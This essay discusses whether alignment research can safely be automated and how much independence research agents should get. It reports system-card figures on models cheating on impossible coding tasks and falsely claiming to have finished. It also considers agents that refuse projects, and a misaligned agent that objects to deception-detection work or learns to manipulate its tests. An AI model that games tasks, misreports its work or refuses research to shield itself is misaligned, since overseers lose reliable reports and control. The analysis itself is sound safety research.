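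For example, suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong. The first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't help you predict whether any other is, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were fully independent. An analyst who checked every pair and concluded that the papers were independent would put the risk of all three being wrong at half its true value.

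Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to do the hard fuzzy tasks reliably at the first attempt, because a developer might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. They doubt that practice on easier tasks is enough. For example, an agent might be trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests very accurately, but developers couldn't use its predictions to judge honesty if the tests don't measure it.

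The paper shows how this failure could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It cites system cards in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures show that models mislead people under pressure, but they are weak evidence about errors that nobody can catch, because the developers caught this behaviour.

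### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is one of the proposals behind Bowkis and colleagues' sketch of an automated programme. Carlsmith also worries about evaluation, but he thinks the worst of the problem is confined to conceptual work, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. He distinguishes this from empirical work, which experiments can check.

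Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can evaluate the result, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. An argument about what a system far more capable than people would want does count, because it resembles philosophy or forecasting, where people have a worse record of recognising good work.

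Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is comparable to biology, physics or computer science. Companies will have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at such sciences, including the parts that require conceptual thinking, and alignment researchers could benefit from that progress. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research as well as top human researchers, without first needing major conceptual advances that no experiment could check. That AI could then help with the remaining work. He sets aside deliberate deception by the agents as a separate problem.

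An experiment can test an objection only after someone has raised it. If an agent reports that a study ignores false alarms, the director can measure them. If it reports that nothing is missing, the director has no comparable way to check. Carlsmith answers that other sciences have the same problem. A company that wants a better design for a language model, for example, can't easily tell whether its agents have overlooked one. This is a good reason to expect alignment to be no harder to automate than those sciences. It is less reassuring about safety, because an alignment team that overlooks a fatal flaw may not get another attempt, while a company that overlooks a better design loses only some efficiency. Carlsmith accepts that improving AI's capabilities may be inherently easier to automate than aligning it.

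The main disagreement is over how much of alignment research experiments can check. Bowkis and colleagues think that even a well-run experiment leaves a fuzzy question about whether its result applies to the system that matters. Suppose an agent's experiment on a small model has a 95% chance of being correct, and the judgment that the result carries over to a much larger model has a 60% chance. If the two are independent, there is a 57% chance that both are right. Better automated experiments might raise the first figure to 99%, but the combined chance would rise only to 59%. Carlsmith thinks experiments on a series of increasingly capable models could raise the second figure too. They probably could when the steps between models are small, but they help less if behaviour changes suddenly, for example when a system becomes able to recognise and manipulate its tests.

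### How much independence to allow

Neither argument implies that agents should act on their own views of what is worth studying. The main reason to limit their independence is that people can't yet tell a sound objection from a persuasive mistake. Even the AI safety researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed on proposals only about as often as they would have by chance before they discussed them.

Suppose that 10 of 100 research briefs are flawed, and that an agent objects to 8 of the flawed briefs and 18 of the sound ones. If the agent could abandon any project it objected to, it would stop 8 flawed projects and 18 sound ones. If it could only report its 26 objections, every project could continue while the director reads them.

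A misaligned agent might object to research that could expose it, such as work on detecting deception, and could do so in the same words as an honest agent. Strict obedience has an advantage here, because any refusal is a clear warning sign. If an agent may refuse on principle, its overseers have to work out whether a refusal reflects good values, an error or a hidden aim.

OpenAI also gives a political reason. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a vast scale. In research, a developer's scientific opinions could spread in the same way. If every laboratory's agents declined projects that one company's model rated as unpromising, whole fields could lose the disagreements that help them correct mistakes.

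These are good reasons to restrict what agents do, but weaker reasons to restrict what they say. If the agent in the example stays silent, all ten flawed projects go ahead. Suppose it reports its objections to reviewers who judge 60% of them correctly and cancel a project whenever an objection convinces them. They would stop about 5 flawed projects and 7 sound ones. Even with such poor reviewers, hearing the objections would be worthwhile if running a flawed project did more than 1.5 times as much harm as cancelling a sound one. A flawed safety assessment could easily do that much harm. Reviewers can also do better by ordering another test before cancelling a project.

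This reply is weaker if the agent is misaligned, because the few sound projects the agent talks people out of may be the most important ones. It also holds only if somebody has time to read the objections. A thousand agents could produce more objections than any team can judge, and reviewers who are used to false alarms may start to ignore them. Asking agents to attach a test to each objection would help, but people would still have to judge most objections to a concept or a measure of success themselves.

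It also matters who hears an objection. The Spec asks GPT to raise disagreements through proper channels where they exist. If the only channel is the person directing the research, that person decides whether anyone else learns of a problem with their own framing. A laboratory could send a copy of each objection to someone outside the project who has no stake in its success. This reviewer could order a test but not take over the research.
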